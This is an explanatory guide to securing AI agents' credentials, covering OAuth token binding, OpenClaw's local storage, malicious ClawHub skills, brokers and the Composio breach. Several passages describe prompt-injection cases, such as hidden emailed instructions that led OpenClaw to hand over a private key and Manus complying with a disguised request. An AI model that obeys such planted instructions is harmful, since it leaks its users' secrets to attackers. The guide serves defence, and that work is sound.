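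The maker of a hosted agent can keep an application secret on its own servers, and the provider can require that secret each time the agent renews its access token. A thief then needs both the secret and the refresh token. The intruders who used ARTEX searched GitHub for secrets of this kind.

### Restricting a token to one service

An access token may work at several services run by the same provider. If an agent sends one to a calendar service, anyone who breaks into that service could use the token to read the user's contacts. Audience restriction prevents this by naming the service that should accept the token.

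Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, published in 2020 as RFC 8707, define a `resource` parameter for this purpose. In their example, a user approves access to both a calendar and contacts. The agent then asks for a token with this line in its request:

```text
resource=https://cal.example.com/
```

The provider returns an access token that lasts one hour and works only at the calendar service. When the agent needs contacts, it uses its refresh token to get a separate access token for the contacts service. Each service checks the token's `aud` field and rejects tokens meant for other services.

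This also helps against a fake service. If someone tricks the agent into connecting to a counterfeit calendar at another address, the agent requests a token for that address. The provider can refuse, and if it issues a token anyway, the real calendar will reject it. For this to work, the agent has to name the address it is about to contact, not a general label such as "calendar".

Requesting one token for several services loses much of the benefit. Campbell and colleagues explain that the token carries every requested scope at every named service, as far as each service recognises the scope. Suppose an agent needs to read mail and change the calendar, and the provider uses the general scopes "read" and "write". A combined token would also allow changing mail and reading the calendar. Separate tokens can carry only the two permissions the agent needs.

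Audience restriction doesn't protect the service named in the token, so a thief with a mailbox token can still read the mailbox. The refresh token also keeps the full original grant, so anyone who steals it may be able to request access tokens for every service the user approved.

#### Why MCP servers must not forward tokens

An MCP server often sits between the agent and another service. For example, the agent might ask the server to search for invoices, and the server would then call the mail provider. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent, even though that would be the simplest design.

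A forwarded token would have to work at both the MCP server and the mail service. Anyone who broke into the server could take the token and use the mailbox directly, bypassing any limits on the server's tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding makes incidents harder to investigate, because the mail provider's logs may not identify the server that sent the request. A server that forwards tokens without checking them can also help a thief hide where a request came from.

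The rules therefore call for separate tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires agents to name the intended MCP server in the `resource` parameter of every token request, even if the provider doesn't support that parameter. The server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. To reach the mailbox, the server needs a separate token from the mail provider.

The server still has no prescribed way to get that second token on the user's behalf, which is the gap South described. Tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reports that developers have asked for explicit support for token exchange, but that the current rules, dated July 28, 2026, don't prescribe it. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* reports that audience-restricted tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, so the main requirement predates the July revision. That revision did deprecate the automatic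 registration that South criticised.

Separate tokens don't help if an attacker can bypass the user's consent. Some MCP servers always use the same client ID with a mail provider. After the user approves that ID, the provider may set a cookie so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker can register a program with the MCP server and send the user a link that starts a new authorization. When the user opens it, the mail provider recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the MCP server sends the authorization code to the attacker. To prevent this, MCP requires such servers to get the user's consent for each new program.

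MCP's authorization rules are also optional and cover only servers that communicate over the web. An MCP server running as a local program is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means an API key in an environment variable.

### Requiring proof of a private key

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without a matching private key. The usual method for applications on a user's device is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published in 2023 as RFC 9449, describe how it works. For Sam's mail agent, the steps are:

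1. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone.
2. When the agent exchanges its authorization code for tokens, it attaches a short signed statement, called a DPoP proof, that contains the public key.
3. The provider uses the public key to check the signature. It then issues an access token containing a hash of that key. If the agent is a public client, the provider ties the refresh token to the same key.
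4. For each request to the mail service, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the access token.
5. The mail service checks the signature, hashes the public key in the proof, and compares the result with the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof matches the request.

The token from the provider contains an extra field like this, with the hash shortened here:

```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..." }
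```

The main part of a proof for reading messages might be:

```json
{
  "jti": "q7Vd2mXo81LcTz0e",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://api.mail.example/messages",
  "iat": 1796461500,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ..."
}
```

The `jti` field uniquely identifies this proof. `htm` and `htu` give the type of request and its address, and `iat` gives the time of signing, here 09:05 UTC on December 5, 2026. `ath` is a hash of the access token, so nobody can use the proof with a different token.

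A thief who finds only the access token in a log can't sign a proof. If the log also contains the proof, the thief can try to resend both, but only to the same address and for a short time. A service that records each `jti` will reject the second attempt. This may be hard for services with many servers, because all the servers have to share that record.

The proof doesn't cover the contents of a request. A thief who captured a proof for sending an email could attach it to a message with a different recipient if the service didn't check for reuse. Encryption normally prevents outsiders from capturing proofs in transit, but proofs can still leak from logs. Kasselman and colleagues describe a stricter method, HTTP Message Signatures, that can also sign a hash of the contents.

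An attacker with brief access to the key can sign proofs with future dates and use them later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a work computer and takes them home. To prevent this, a service can send the agent an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and require it in the next proof. The attacker can't sign a value that the service hasn't yet chosen. Even without a nonce, the `ath` field ensures that proofs prepared for the mail service stop working when the current access token expires.

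Proof of possession works only if the service checks it. A service that doesn't recognise DPoP will probably ignore the extra field and accept the token from anyone. Services that support both kinds of token must reject a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, or a thief could leave the proof out.

DPoP proofs also identify their signing algorithm, so a provider can stop accepting an algorithm that becomes unsafe. The hash function is harder to change, because DPoP uses only SHA-256 and a replacement would need a new specification.

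#### Mutual TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections to web addresses that begin with "https". Normally only the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how a provider can tie a token to the agent's certificate. This certificate can be self-signed, so the agent doesn't necessarily need one from an outside authority.

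With mutual TLS, the service compares the certificate on the connection with the fingerprint tied to the token. The agent doesn't have to sign a separate proof for each request, and TLS protects the request's full contents as well as its address. Mutual TLS therefore protects better than DPoP against replayed or altered requests.

Mutual TLS is harder to use when a proxy sits between the agent and the service. Many websites have a proxy that ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the service, so the service doesn't receive the agent's certificate directly. The proxy can pass on the certificate in a separate field, but it must remove any such field that arrives from outside, or an attacker could supply someone else's certificate. DPoP proofs can pass through a proxy with the rest of the request.

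Mutual TLS is also awkward for browser applications, partly because browsers handle client certificates poorly. It suits hosted agents whose maker controls the servers and connections. DPoP is usually the better choice for an agent on a personal laptop.

### Support for bound tokens

A bound token works only with a particular private key. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP and that FAPI 2.0, a security standard used in banking, accepts it. Semicolony's *DPoP*, an undated reference page, lists Okta and Auth0 as offering DPoP alongside bearer tokens. Oracle's software supports mutual TLS. Okta, Auth0 and Oracle sell tools that other companies use to build sign-in systems, so their support doesn't show that any particular mail, calendar or code service checks for a private key.

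The current MCP rules require agents to send access tokens as bearer tokens, which a thief can copy and use. Optional extensions can add other methods, but support for those methods matters less if the connection to the agent doesn't use them.

DPoP can protect the refresh token even when the services an agent uses haven't added DPoP support. The provider ties the refresh token to a key and issues ordinary access tokens. If a thief copied both tokens from an agent with one-hour access tokens, the access token would work for another 30 minutes on average, and the thief couldn't renew it without the key.

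A developer can check which kind of token a connection uses. Providers that support DPoP list the algorithms they accept under `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` in their technical settings. When a provider issues a bound access token, the `token_type` in its reply is `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`. Most users never see these replies and will have to ask the agent's maker.

### Misuse of the agent's own access

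Token checks can block a stolen token, but they won't stop an agent that follows an injected instruction, such as one to forward invoices, because the agent has a current token for the right service and signs the request with its own key. If the token expires partway through the task, the agent renews it.

Proof of possession can still help if an injection makes the agent reveal a token. In the Manus experiment, tokens tied to a key would have been useless outside the agent's machine, but only if the researchers' code could neither copy the key nor make the machine sign with it.

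Malware on the user's computer presents the same problem. If the private key is in an ordinary file beside the token, an infostealer can copy both and use them elsewhere. Hardware that never releases the key prevents it from being copied, but malware may still be able to have the hardware sign new proofs while the computer is running. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker can send these proofs to another device and make requests from there.

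The attacker normally loses this access when the computer goes offline, which is an improvement over bearer tokens. However, malware that controls the agent's software may be able to get around this limit. It could start a new authorization that needs no action from the user, for instance because the user is already signed in, and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's own key. Those tokens would keep working after the computer goes offline.

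## Storing credentials on the user's own machine

An agent on a laptop often keeps its tokens and private keys in one folder, which can put its users at risk. Criminals began targeting users of OpenClaw, one such agent, within weeks of it becoming popular.

### OpenClaw's files in early 2026

In late January 2026, the project changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, so older installations keep their data in the `.clawdbot` folder and newer ones in `.openclaw`. *OpenClaw security 101* (Sergey, 2026) lists what these folders held in plain text: API keys for AI models, WhatsApp credentials, Telegram and Discord tokens, and the agent's memories of past conversations. In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) examined the code that February and found that the folders also held unencrypted OAuth tokens.

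Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that deleted keys sometimes remained in `.bak` files, which are copies of a file's older versions. A leftover copy is harmless if the user has revoked the key with the service that issued it. The danger is that a user deletes a key from the agent's settings and assumes that this cancels it. The agent loses access either way, so the user sees no sign that the key still works.

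### The theft that Hudson Rock found

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that an infostealer had copied an OpenClaw user's files. Its chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018. It copied files whose extensions or folder names suggested secrets. The agent's folder matched, although the malware had no component written for OpenClaw.

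| File | Contents | Possible use by a thief |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | The gateway token, the user's email address and the location of the agent's working folder | Give the agent orders, if the thief can connect to it |
| `device.json` | The device's public and private keys | Sign messages as the user's device and perhaps pass checks meant to recognise it |
| `soul.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `MEMORY.md` | The agent's instructions and memory | Learn about the user's messages, plans and habits |

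OpenClaw's gateway receives orders and passes them to the model and its tools. Huang found that by default it accepts connections only from the same computer, so a thief elsewhere would have needed more than the token unless the user had opened the gateway to the internet, as many had. Losing the private key was probably worse, because OpenClaw uses that key to recognise a trusted device and it was stored unprotected in an ordinary file.

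Hudson Rock described a single infected machine and did not report that anyone had used the stolen files. Its warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity came from its own AI system's assessment of what was possible. It also predicted that malware makers would soon add components to decrypt and read agents' files, as they had already done for Chrome and Telegram.

Cleaning up the agent's folder doesn't protect credentials stored in the browser. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that infostealers were copying Claude session cookies and using up the owners' paid allowance.

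### Malicious skills

An attacker can also read these files by persuading the user to install a skill. According to Auth0, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and nobody reviewed the code. Since skills share the agent's access, a weather skill can open the file that contains the mailbox token.

Koi (2026), a security company that sells tools for screening software, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. On a Mac, the attack went like this:

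1. The user installs a skill with an ordinary name, such as a YouTube summariser.
2. The skill's documentation lists a "prerequisite" and links to a page with a command to paste into the Mac's Terminal.
3. The command displays a harmless-looking web address but also contains a second, disguised command.
4. The disguised command downloads Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.
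5. Atomic Stealer copies browser data, passwords from the Mac's Keychain, the keys used to log in to other computers, and files from common folders.

The other six skills used different methods. One, a supposed weather tool called rankaj, read the agent's `.env` file, which is a text file of keys and settings, and sent it to an outside web address. Two others worked as advertised, but a command hidden around line 180 of their code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

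Huang describes a scanner in OpenClaw that checks skills line by line for suspicious patterns. A scanner like this could catch rankaj, but it has fewer patterns to detect in a skill whose only harmful part is a paragraph of instructions to the user.

#### Later counts

By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. Auth0 says a similar number made up roughly 20% of the marketplace, which doesn't fit Koi's totals. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17%, which covers only the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks.

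These are counts of skills, not victims. Auth0 reports that one malicious skill reached first place on ClawHub and had thousands of downloads, but download figures were easy to fake. Sergey describes a researcher who published a harmless test skill and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, although real people in seven countries also installed it.

Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports a separate audit by the security company Snyk, which found that 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposed keys, tokens or passwords to the language model. Snyk was looking for careless handling of secrets, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Koi's.

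Attacks continued after the first campaign. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, two of which installed infostealers on Macs. In September, attackers took over the release process of MemTensor, which makes a memory add-on for OpenClaw, and published versions containing a credential stealer. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) explains that the stealer ran when the gateway started or when the agent looked something up in its memory. Checking the publisher's reputation would not have helped, because the publisher was genuine. On November 30, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) described similar attacks on users of Anthropic's coding agent.

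### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw (2026) added commands for managing secrets in its release of February 26. `openclaw secrets audit` looks for readable keys in the places where OpenClaw normally keeps them, and two other commands replace those keys with references. OpenClaw then fetches each key from the location in its reference, which may be an environment variable, another file or a password manager such as 1Password. OpenClaw deliberately makes no backup of the old keys, so the process doesn't create new copies like the `.bak` files.

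References are optional, however. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* described them in October as an addition to the older method, and a user who upgraded without running the commands may still have readable keys on disk. OpenClaw also doesn't support references for OAuth refresh tokens, because it can read a secret through a reference but can't write a new one, and a refresh token may need replacing after every use.

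Some credentials have moved since February, and others are where they were:

| Credential | February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins for AI models | A JSON file for each agent | A SQLite database for each agent |
| WhatsApp credentials | A JSON file | The same JSON file |
| Telegram bot token | Configuration file, environment variable or separate token file | The same |
| Discord bot token | Configuration file or environment variable | The same, or a reference |
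| Slack tokens | Configuration file or environment variable | The same |

Moving keys into a SQLite database, which is stored in a single file, may defeat malware that looks for particular JSON files, but not malware that copies the entire folder. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume that anything in the folder may contain secrets, and to let only their own account read it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw also relies on file permissions. It keeps credentials in a plain-text JSON file that only the owner's account can open, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

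OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, made it harder to keep track of which credentials an agent holds. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that setup now searches the computer for API keys and existing sign-ins to ChatGPT, Codex and Claude, then saves the one the user chooses. The agent may therefore hold a credential that its user never typed in. To start faster, OpenClaw also keeps part of the conversation unencrypted in the browser's profile folder, which infostealers routinely copy.

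#### Placeholders instead of keys

OpenClaw now has a shared store for secrets with two settings. The agent can print and send any value marked as agent-readable. A value marked as protected never appears in the agent's conversation, and the user can type it into a masked prompt instead of the chat. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes an additional feature, off by default, that lets the agent use a protected key without seeing it:

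1. The user saves an OpenAI key as protected and names `api.openai.com` as the only address that may receive it.
2. When the agent runs a command, OpenClaw supplies an encrypted placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder, through a small relay program on the same computer.
4. The relay checks the address, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
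5. If the request is for any other address, the relay refuses it.

If an injected instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger can't use it. The agent can still misuse the key at OpenAI, for instance by running up a bill, and it can send the user's other data anywhere unless the user also restricts where that data can go.

A larger gap is that the feature works only for commands that run directly on the gateway's computer, because commands in OpenClaw's sandbox, a walled-off area for running code, don't receive the placeholders. A command that runs directly on the computer can usually open any file that the agent's account can open, including the database with the real keys. OpenClaw's *Secrets* states that the store doesn't stop an agent that runs commands this way from reading files, and that preventing this is the sandbox's role.

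Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, combines the two protections. Its commands run in a sandbox that contains only placeholder keys, while the relay and the real keys stay outside, according to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Desktop operating systems mostly grant access to files by user account, not by program. If Sam starts a text editor, an agent and, by mistake, an infostealer, all three run under Sam's account. File permissions can keep out other users of the computer, but they don't distinguish between the programs Sam runs.

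If OpenClaw encrypted every credential on Sam's laptop, the agent would still need to decrypt them while Sam is asleep. The decryption key would therefore have to be somewhere the agent can get it without Sam's help, such as another file or the system's password store. Malware running under Sam's account could usually read that file or request the key from the store too. It could also run the agent's own software to decrypt the credentials.

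Sam could instead type a password each time the agent starts, which would protect the files while the agent is off. Once the agent is running, the credentials are in its memory. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* describes how the gateway loads them at startup. Some systems let one program read the memory of another that runs under the same account. A malicious skill may not need to read that memory, because it can use the agent's own tools. An agent that follows an injected instruction also already has the decrypted credentials it needs.

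Encryption does defeat simpler thefts. The malware in Hudson Rock's case copied files by name, so encrypted files would have been useless to the thief unless the malware also took the key. This protection lasts only until malware makers add a step to fetch the key, which Hudson Rock expects them to do.

### Comparing the storage options

A plain file is the easiest option and the weakest. Whole-disk encryption, which macOS and Windows offer, protects it if someone steals the computer while it is switched off. It doesn't protect against malware, because the system decrypts files for every program once the user has signed in. Backups need their own encryption. If the freelance programmer's nightly backup goes to an unencrypted drive, the drive will hold readable copies of the mailbox and calendar tokens.

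Environment variables keep a key out of the configuration file, but the value usually comes from another file, such as `.env`. A program also passes its variables to the programs it starts unless its developer prevents this. On November 10, OpenClaw fixed two cases in which helper programs received secrets they didn't need, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026). An agent that can run commands can also print its variables with `printenv`.

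An operating-system keychain encrypts stored passwords and unlocks them when the user signs in. A Mac can limit an entry to certain programs and ask the user before another program reads it. On Windows and many Linux desktops, any program the user runs after signing in can normally request an entry. Atomic Stealer gets around the Mac's protection by showing a fake system message that asks for the password. Keychain support can also introduce bugs. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in how OpenClaw saved refreshed Claude credentials to the Mac's Keychain. OpenClaw inserted the token's text into a system command, so a specially made token could have caused other commands to run. OpenClaw fixed this in February.

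Hardware storage, in a chip in the computer or on a separate security key, suits the private keys used for DPoP and mutual TLS. It doesn't suit an API key, because the agent has to send the whole key with every request. Some security keys require a touch for each signature. This largely stops malware from signing with them, but it also prevents an agent from working unattended.

A separate user account gives the agent its own files, and the operating system keeps them apart from the user's. A virtual machine separates more, including the agent's programs and system settings. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* goes further and recommends a spare computer or a rented server. OpenClaw advises companies not to sign the agent's account in to a personal password manager, browser profile, or Apple or Google account, and this advice also applies at home.

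The table assumes that the agent can run commands, that it runs under the user's account except in the last two rows, and that the infostealer starts in the user's account.

| Storage | Thief with a copied disk | Infostealer | Malicious skill | Agent misled by prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Stopped only if the disk is encrypted | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Environment variable | Stopped if the disk is encrypted or no file contains the value | Rarely stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
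| Operating-system keychain | Stopped if the login password is strong | Sometimes stopped on a Mac, rarely elsewhere | Rarely stopped | Rarely stopped |
| Hardware-held key | Stopped | Can't copy the key, but can use it while the computer is on | Can't copy the key, but can use it | Can't reveal the key, but can use it |
| Separate user account | Stopped only if the disk is encrypted | Stopped, unless it gets an administrator's password | Gets the agent's credentials, but not the user's | Can reveal the agent's credentials, but not the user's |
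| Virtual machine | Stopped only if its disk or the computer's disk is encrypted | Can often copy the machine's disk file, which is useless if encrypted | Gets the agent's credentials, but not the user's | Can reveal the agent's credentials, but not the user's |

Kaspersky's examples show why the last column matters. Matvey Kukuy, who runs Archestra.AI, emailed hidden instructions to an inbox linked to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. In another test, it posted a listing of the home folder to a group chat because someone asked it to. Running the agent under a separate account would have limited both leaks to the agent's own files.

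The freelance programmer would probably benefit most from running the agent under a separate account without administrator rights, on an encrypted disk. The agent could then not reach the programmer's own passwords, browser cookies or client files, but it also could not open a document on the desktop until the programmer copied it to a shared folder. The agent's skills would still have access to its five credentials, so these still need narrow scopes and spending limits. For stronger isolation of the keys, OpenClaw refers users to outside tools such as 1Password and Vault.

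### Checking a machine

#### Search for stray copies

OpenClaw's audit command is a good start, but a clean result covers only the files it knows about. To search more widely, the user can look for a short piece from the middle of a real key. These two commands work on a Mac or Linux computer, with an invented piece as the example:

```sh
grep -rlF "8fK2xQ7b" ~ 2>/dev/null
find ~ -name "*.bak*" 2>/dev/null
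```

The first command searches for only a piece of the key, which keeps the full key out of the terminal's history. It prints the name of every readable file in the home folder that contains the piece, without printing the key. The second command lists backup files that may contain older keys. Neither command looks inside compressed archives. Backup drives and online storage need separate searches. If a copy turns up somewhere unexpected, OpenClaw advises treating it as a live secret until the user deletes it or moves it out of the agent's reach. Replacing the key is safer because it also disables copies that the search missed.

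#### Test what the agent can read

To test what the agent can read, the user can put a text file with a made-up phrase next to something sensitive, such as a folder of client contracts, and ask the agent to read the phrase back. The user can also add an environment variable with a harmless value and ask for it by name. Asking the agent to print all environment variables would put the real keys in its transcript.

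A refusal from the agent doesn't count as a pass. The model may decline a plain request and comply with a disguised one, as Manus did in Salt Security's experiment. What counts is an error from the operating system. If the agent has its own account, named `agent` here, the user can test this without involving the model:

```sh
sudo -u agent cat /Users/sam/contracts/marker.txt
```

Trying to read the credential file from another account on the machine should fail with "Permission denied". Some systems let other accounts read parts of a home folder by default, so the test is worth running even right after setting up a new account.

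#### Plant a fake key

Security teams also plant credentials that no legitimate program has a reason to use. The usual kind is a working key that grants no permissions in an empty cloud account. When someone tries the key, the cloud provider records the attempt, and a monitoring service emails the owner the time and the IP address it came from. The security company Thinkst offers such keys free through its Canarytokens website.

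The programmer could put a different fake key in each of three places: the agent's `.env` file, the nightly backup and an old project folder. An alert would then show which copy someone took. The programmer should keep the list of which key is where off the computer, and should try one key to make sure the alert arrives. None of the fake keys should go in the agent's settings, because the agent may then trigger an alert in ordinary use.

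A decoy cloud key may trigger an alert quickly. In the thefts that Wiz followed, someone tested each stolen model key within 30 minutes. But a thief looking only for AI keys may ignore a cloud key, and an experienced one may recognise a known decoy, so the lack of an alert doesn't mean that nobody has read the file. An alert means that someone, or possibly the agent itself, has read the file and tried the key. Unless the programmer can quickly trace the attempt to the agent, every real credential stored in the same place needs revoking.

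## Leaving credentials with a broker

A fake key triggers an alert only after someone has read the agent's files. A broker is a service that stores the real credentials outside those files and makes calls for the agent, so the agent can read mail without holding the mailbox token. The user has to trust the broker instead, and in May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio, a broker that connects AI agents to more than 1,000 apps.

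### How a call passes through a broker

The user first connects each account to the broker, either through the usual OAuth consent screen or by pasting in an API key. O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, follows a single call through Composio's system. If Sam's agent were looking for unpaid invoices, the call would go roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the broker the name of an action, such as searching mail, and the connection to use. It includes the search words and a key that the broker issued.
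2. The broker works out whose accounts the request may use. The application sets the user when a session starts, so an injected instruction can't switch the agent to another person's mailbox.
3. The broker checks the action against the rules for that session and refuses anything they don't allow.
4. The broker decrypts the mailbox token, renews it if necessary, adds it to the request and sends the request to the mail provider.
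5. The provider checks the token as usual and returns the messages.
6. The broker passes the messages to the agent but keeps the token.

*Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* (Choubey, 2026) contrasts this with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. A LangChain program usually loads its keys from environment variables and builds each request itself, so a key can end up in the program's memory or logs.

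A broker can run on the same machine as the agent instead of at an outside company. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, gives each agent a small broker of this kind. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the broker adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but can't copy the keys. The broker also limits how often the agent can call, which addresses it can reach and how much data it can send. OpenClaw's relay for protected keys works on the same principle.

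Brokers can also enforce limits that a provider's scopes don't offer, such as letting an agent create Gmail drafts but not send them. Unlike a setting in the agent's own software, this limit still applies if a thief takes over the agent.

#### A test from the agent's side

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether code running in an agent's sandbox can obtain credentials held by a broker. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker they tested. Their code searched environment variables and common credential files, and sent requests to websites that repeat back what they receive, but found no credentials. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code held no GitHub token, which showed that the broker was adding one.

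All 16 security checks passed, but one connection failed because the broker put an economic data service's API key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. The failed call didn't leak anything.

The test covered two connections and did not include redirects, which might send a credential to the wrong address. It also covered the broker only from the agent's side, so it provides no evidence about an attacker inside the broker, as there was at Composio.

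### Vaults that hand out short-lived tokens

A vault also stores credentials, but it gives the agent a token instead of calling the service for it. The agent proves its identity, the vault checks what that agent is allowed to have, and the agent uses the token to contact the service directly. *AI Identity* gives HashiCorp's Vault as an example of a product that can now issue short-lived identities to running programs.

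| | Vault | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A token for the service, usually for minutes or hours | A key that works only at the broker |
| What a thief gets from the agent | Direct access to the service until the token expires | Access through the broker, within its rules, until someone cancels the key |
| Checks on each call | The service's scopes | The broker's rules and the service's scopes |
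| Who handles the user's data | The agent and the service | The agent, the service and the broker |
| Effect of an outage | The agent works until its token expires | The agent stops at once |
| A service that accepts only a fixed API key | The vault has to hand over the key itself | The agent still never holds the key |

The last row matters for personal agents because many of their integrations use fixed keys. Once a vault gives an agent such a key, the agent's logs and memory may hold a copy that never expires.

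*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared several products using their public documentation. It found that HashiCorp's approach for AI agents did not protect credentials from a compromised agent, while two brokers, Aegis and IronClaw, did. None of the three tied the user's approval to one specific operation, which is the main feature of the researchers' own design.

A vault makes sense when an agent moves a lot of data, or when the user doesn't want another company to see it. For an agent that reads mail from strangers and can run commands, a broker is usually safer.

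### Envelope encryption

A broker has to store its tokens in a form that it can decrypt, because it needs the originals to make calls. The usual method is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the keys that encrypt the tokens. Composio gives each customer project its own key, according to O'Leary, and protects those keys with a master key in Amazon's key management service. In outline:

```text
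stored token       = Encrypt(project key, token)
stored project key = Encrypt(master key, project key)
```

To use a token, the broker sends the encrypted project key to the key service, which decrypts it with the master key and returns it. The broker then decrypts the token. The master key never leaves the key service, so a thief who copies the broker's database or a backup can't read the tokens.

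The two layers also make the master key easier to replace. A broker with a million tokens in 1,000 projects would have to re-encrypt only the 1,000 project keys.

Envelope encryption stops protecting tokens once an attacker can run code where the broker decrypts them. The key service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from the broker's, because both come from the same program with the same permissions. The attacker can request the project keys or wait for the program to decrypt a token and copy it from memory. The number of tokens exposed depends on how many the program is allowed to decrypt.

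Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving the outer key from the user's own security device. The broker receives that key only when the user approves an operation, so an attacker who breaks in at another time finds only encrypted data. An attacker who reads the broker's memory during an operation could still get the secret, so the researchers suggest using hardware that isolates memory. Their design also allows standing approvals for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. An agent that works overnight would need a standing approval, and the broker would have to keep the key available while the user slept.

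### The Composio breach

On May 21, 2026, Composio (2026) disclosed that someone had broken into its internal systems. The company said the attacker used AI-generated attack patterns to try many combinations of exploits. One of them gave the attacker access to an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failing connections.

The attacker used this tool to get into the more privileged automated systems that repair those connections. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs its customers' tool calls, and gained further privileges step by step until they could run any code there.

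Composio listed 5,001 exposed GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few dozen others, some of which were its own test accounts. Together these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. It told customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 that morning, Pacific time. One of the stolen GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

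The attacker had probably also reached a cache of 5,241 API keys that customers' software used to call Composio. Anyone who stole these keys could have sent requests through the broker. Composio cancelled them as a precaution, without confirming that anyone had copied them.

The attacker also used Gmail tokens belonging to Composio employees to get into secondary systems where staff signed in through emailed links. Composio advised other companies to turn off this kind of sign-in for similar systems.

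In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) says the attack began with a stolen Gmail token, which gave access to the monitoring tool. Composio's bulletin instead attributes the first entry to exploits and describes the email links separately. Kapoor's company, Material Security, sells protection for email accounts, and the article also treats all 5,241 API keys as stolen. Composio's version is the better guide to what its investigators had established, although it too was written during the investigation.

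Composio did not describe what the attacker had read or changed in customers' accounts, so the 0.3% refers to connections it knew were exposed. The company said the impact beyond them was unknown.

### Cancelling the exposed credentials

Composio first revoked all its users' GitHub tokens, including those not known to be exposed. Early on May 23, it gave every customer 18 hours to replace their API keys before it began deleting the old ones. That afternoon, about 60 hours after the suspicious GitHub activity started, Composio also advised customers to have their own users revoke every connected account.

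Composio's warnings to customers widened. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated that Hatz was not affected, but late on May 23 recommended resetting all accounts. *Composio Security Incident* (2026), by the AI agent vendor Hyperagent, describes a similar change. The company first heard that a few of its customers' GitHub tokens were involved. Two days later, it found other unusual activity itself and switched off all its Composio connections.

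By then, Composio was revoking OAuth tokens for about 100 apps. It said the share of connections it couldn't revoke was under 5%. If that is a share of all its active connections, it could be as many as 85,000 connections. For example, Google refused to revoke certain tokens that a company's administrator had approved, even though the tokens still worked. The administrator had to remove the application instead.

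Composio also said it couldn't revoke most connections that used API keys. This is consistent with the 5% figure if few connections used API keys, or if the figure covered only OAuth. People who had pasted in a key generally had to cancel it themselves at the service that issued it. Composio contacted more than 50 providers so that they could also find and cancel exposed credentials.

Hyperagent checked for itself that providers had revoked its customers' OAuth tokens. It also warned users that disconnecting an account on Hyperagent's settings page would not revoke access at the provider. The grant might appear on the provider's page under Composio's name, which a Hyperagent user might not recognise. Anyone listing an agent's credentials should therefore ask its maker which brokers it uses.

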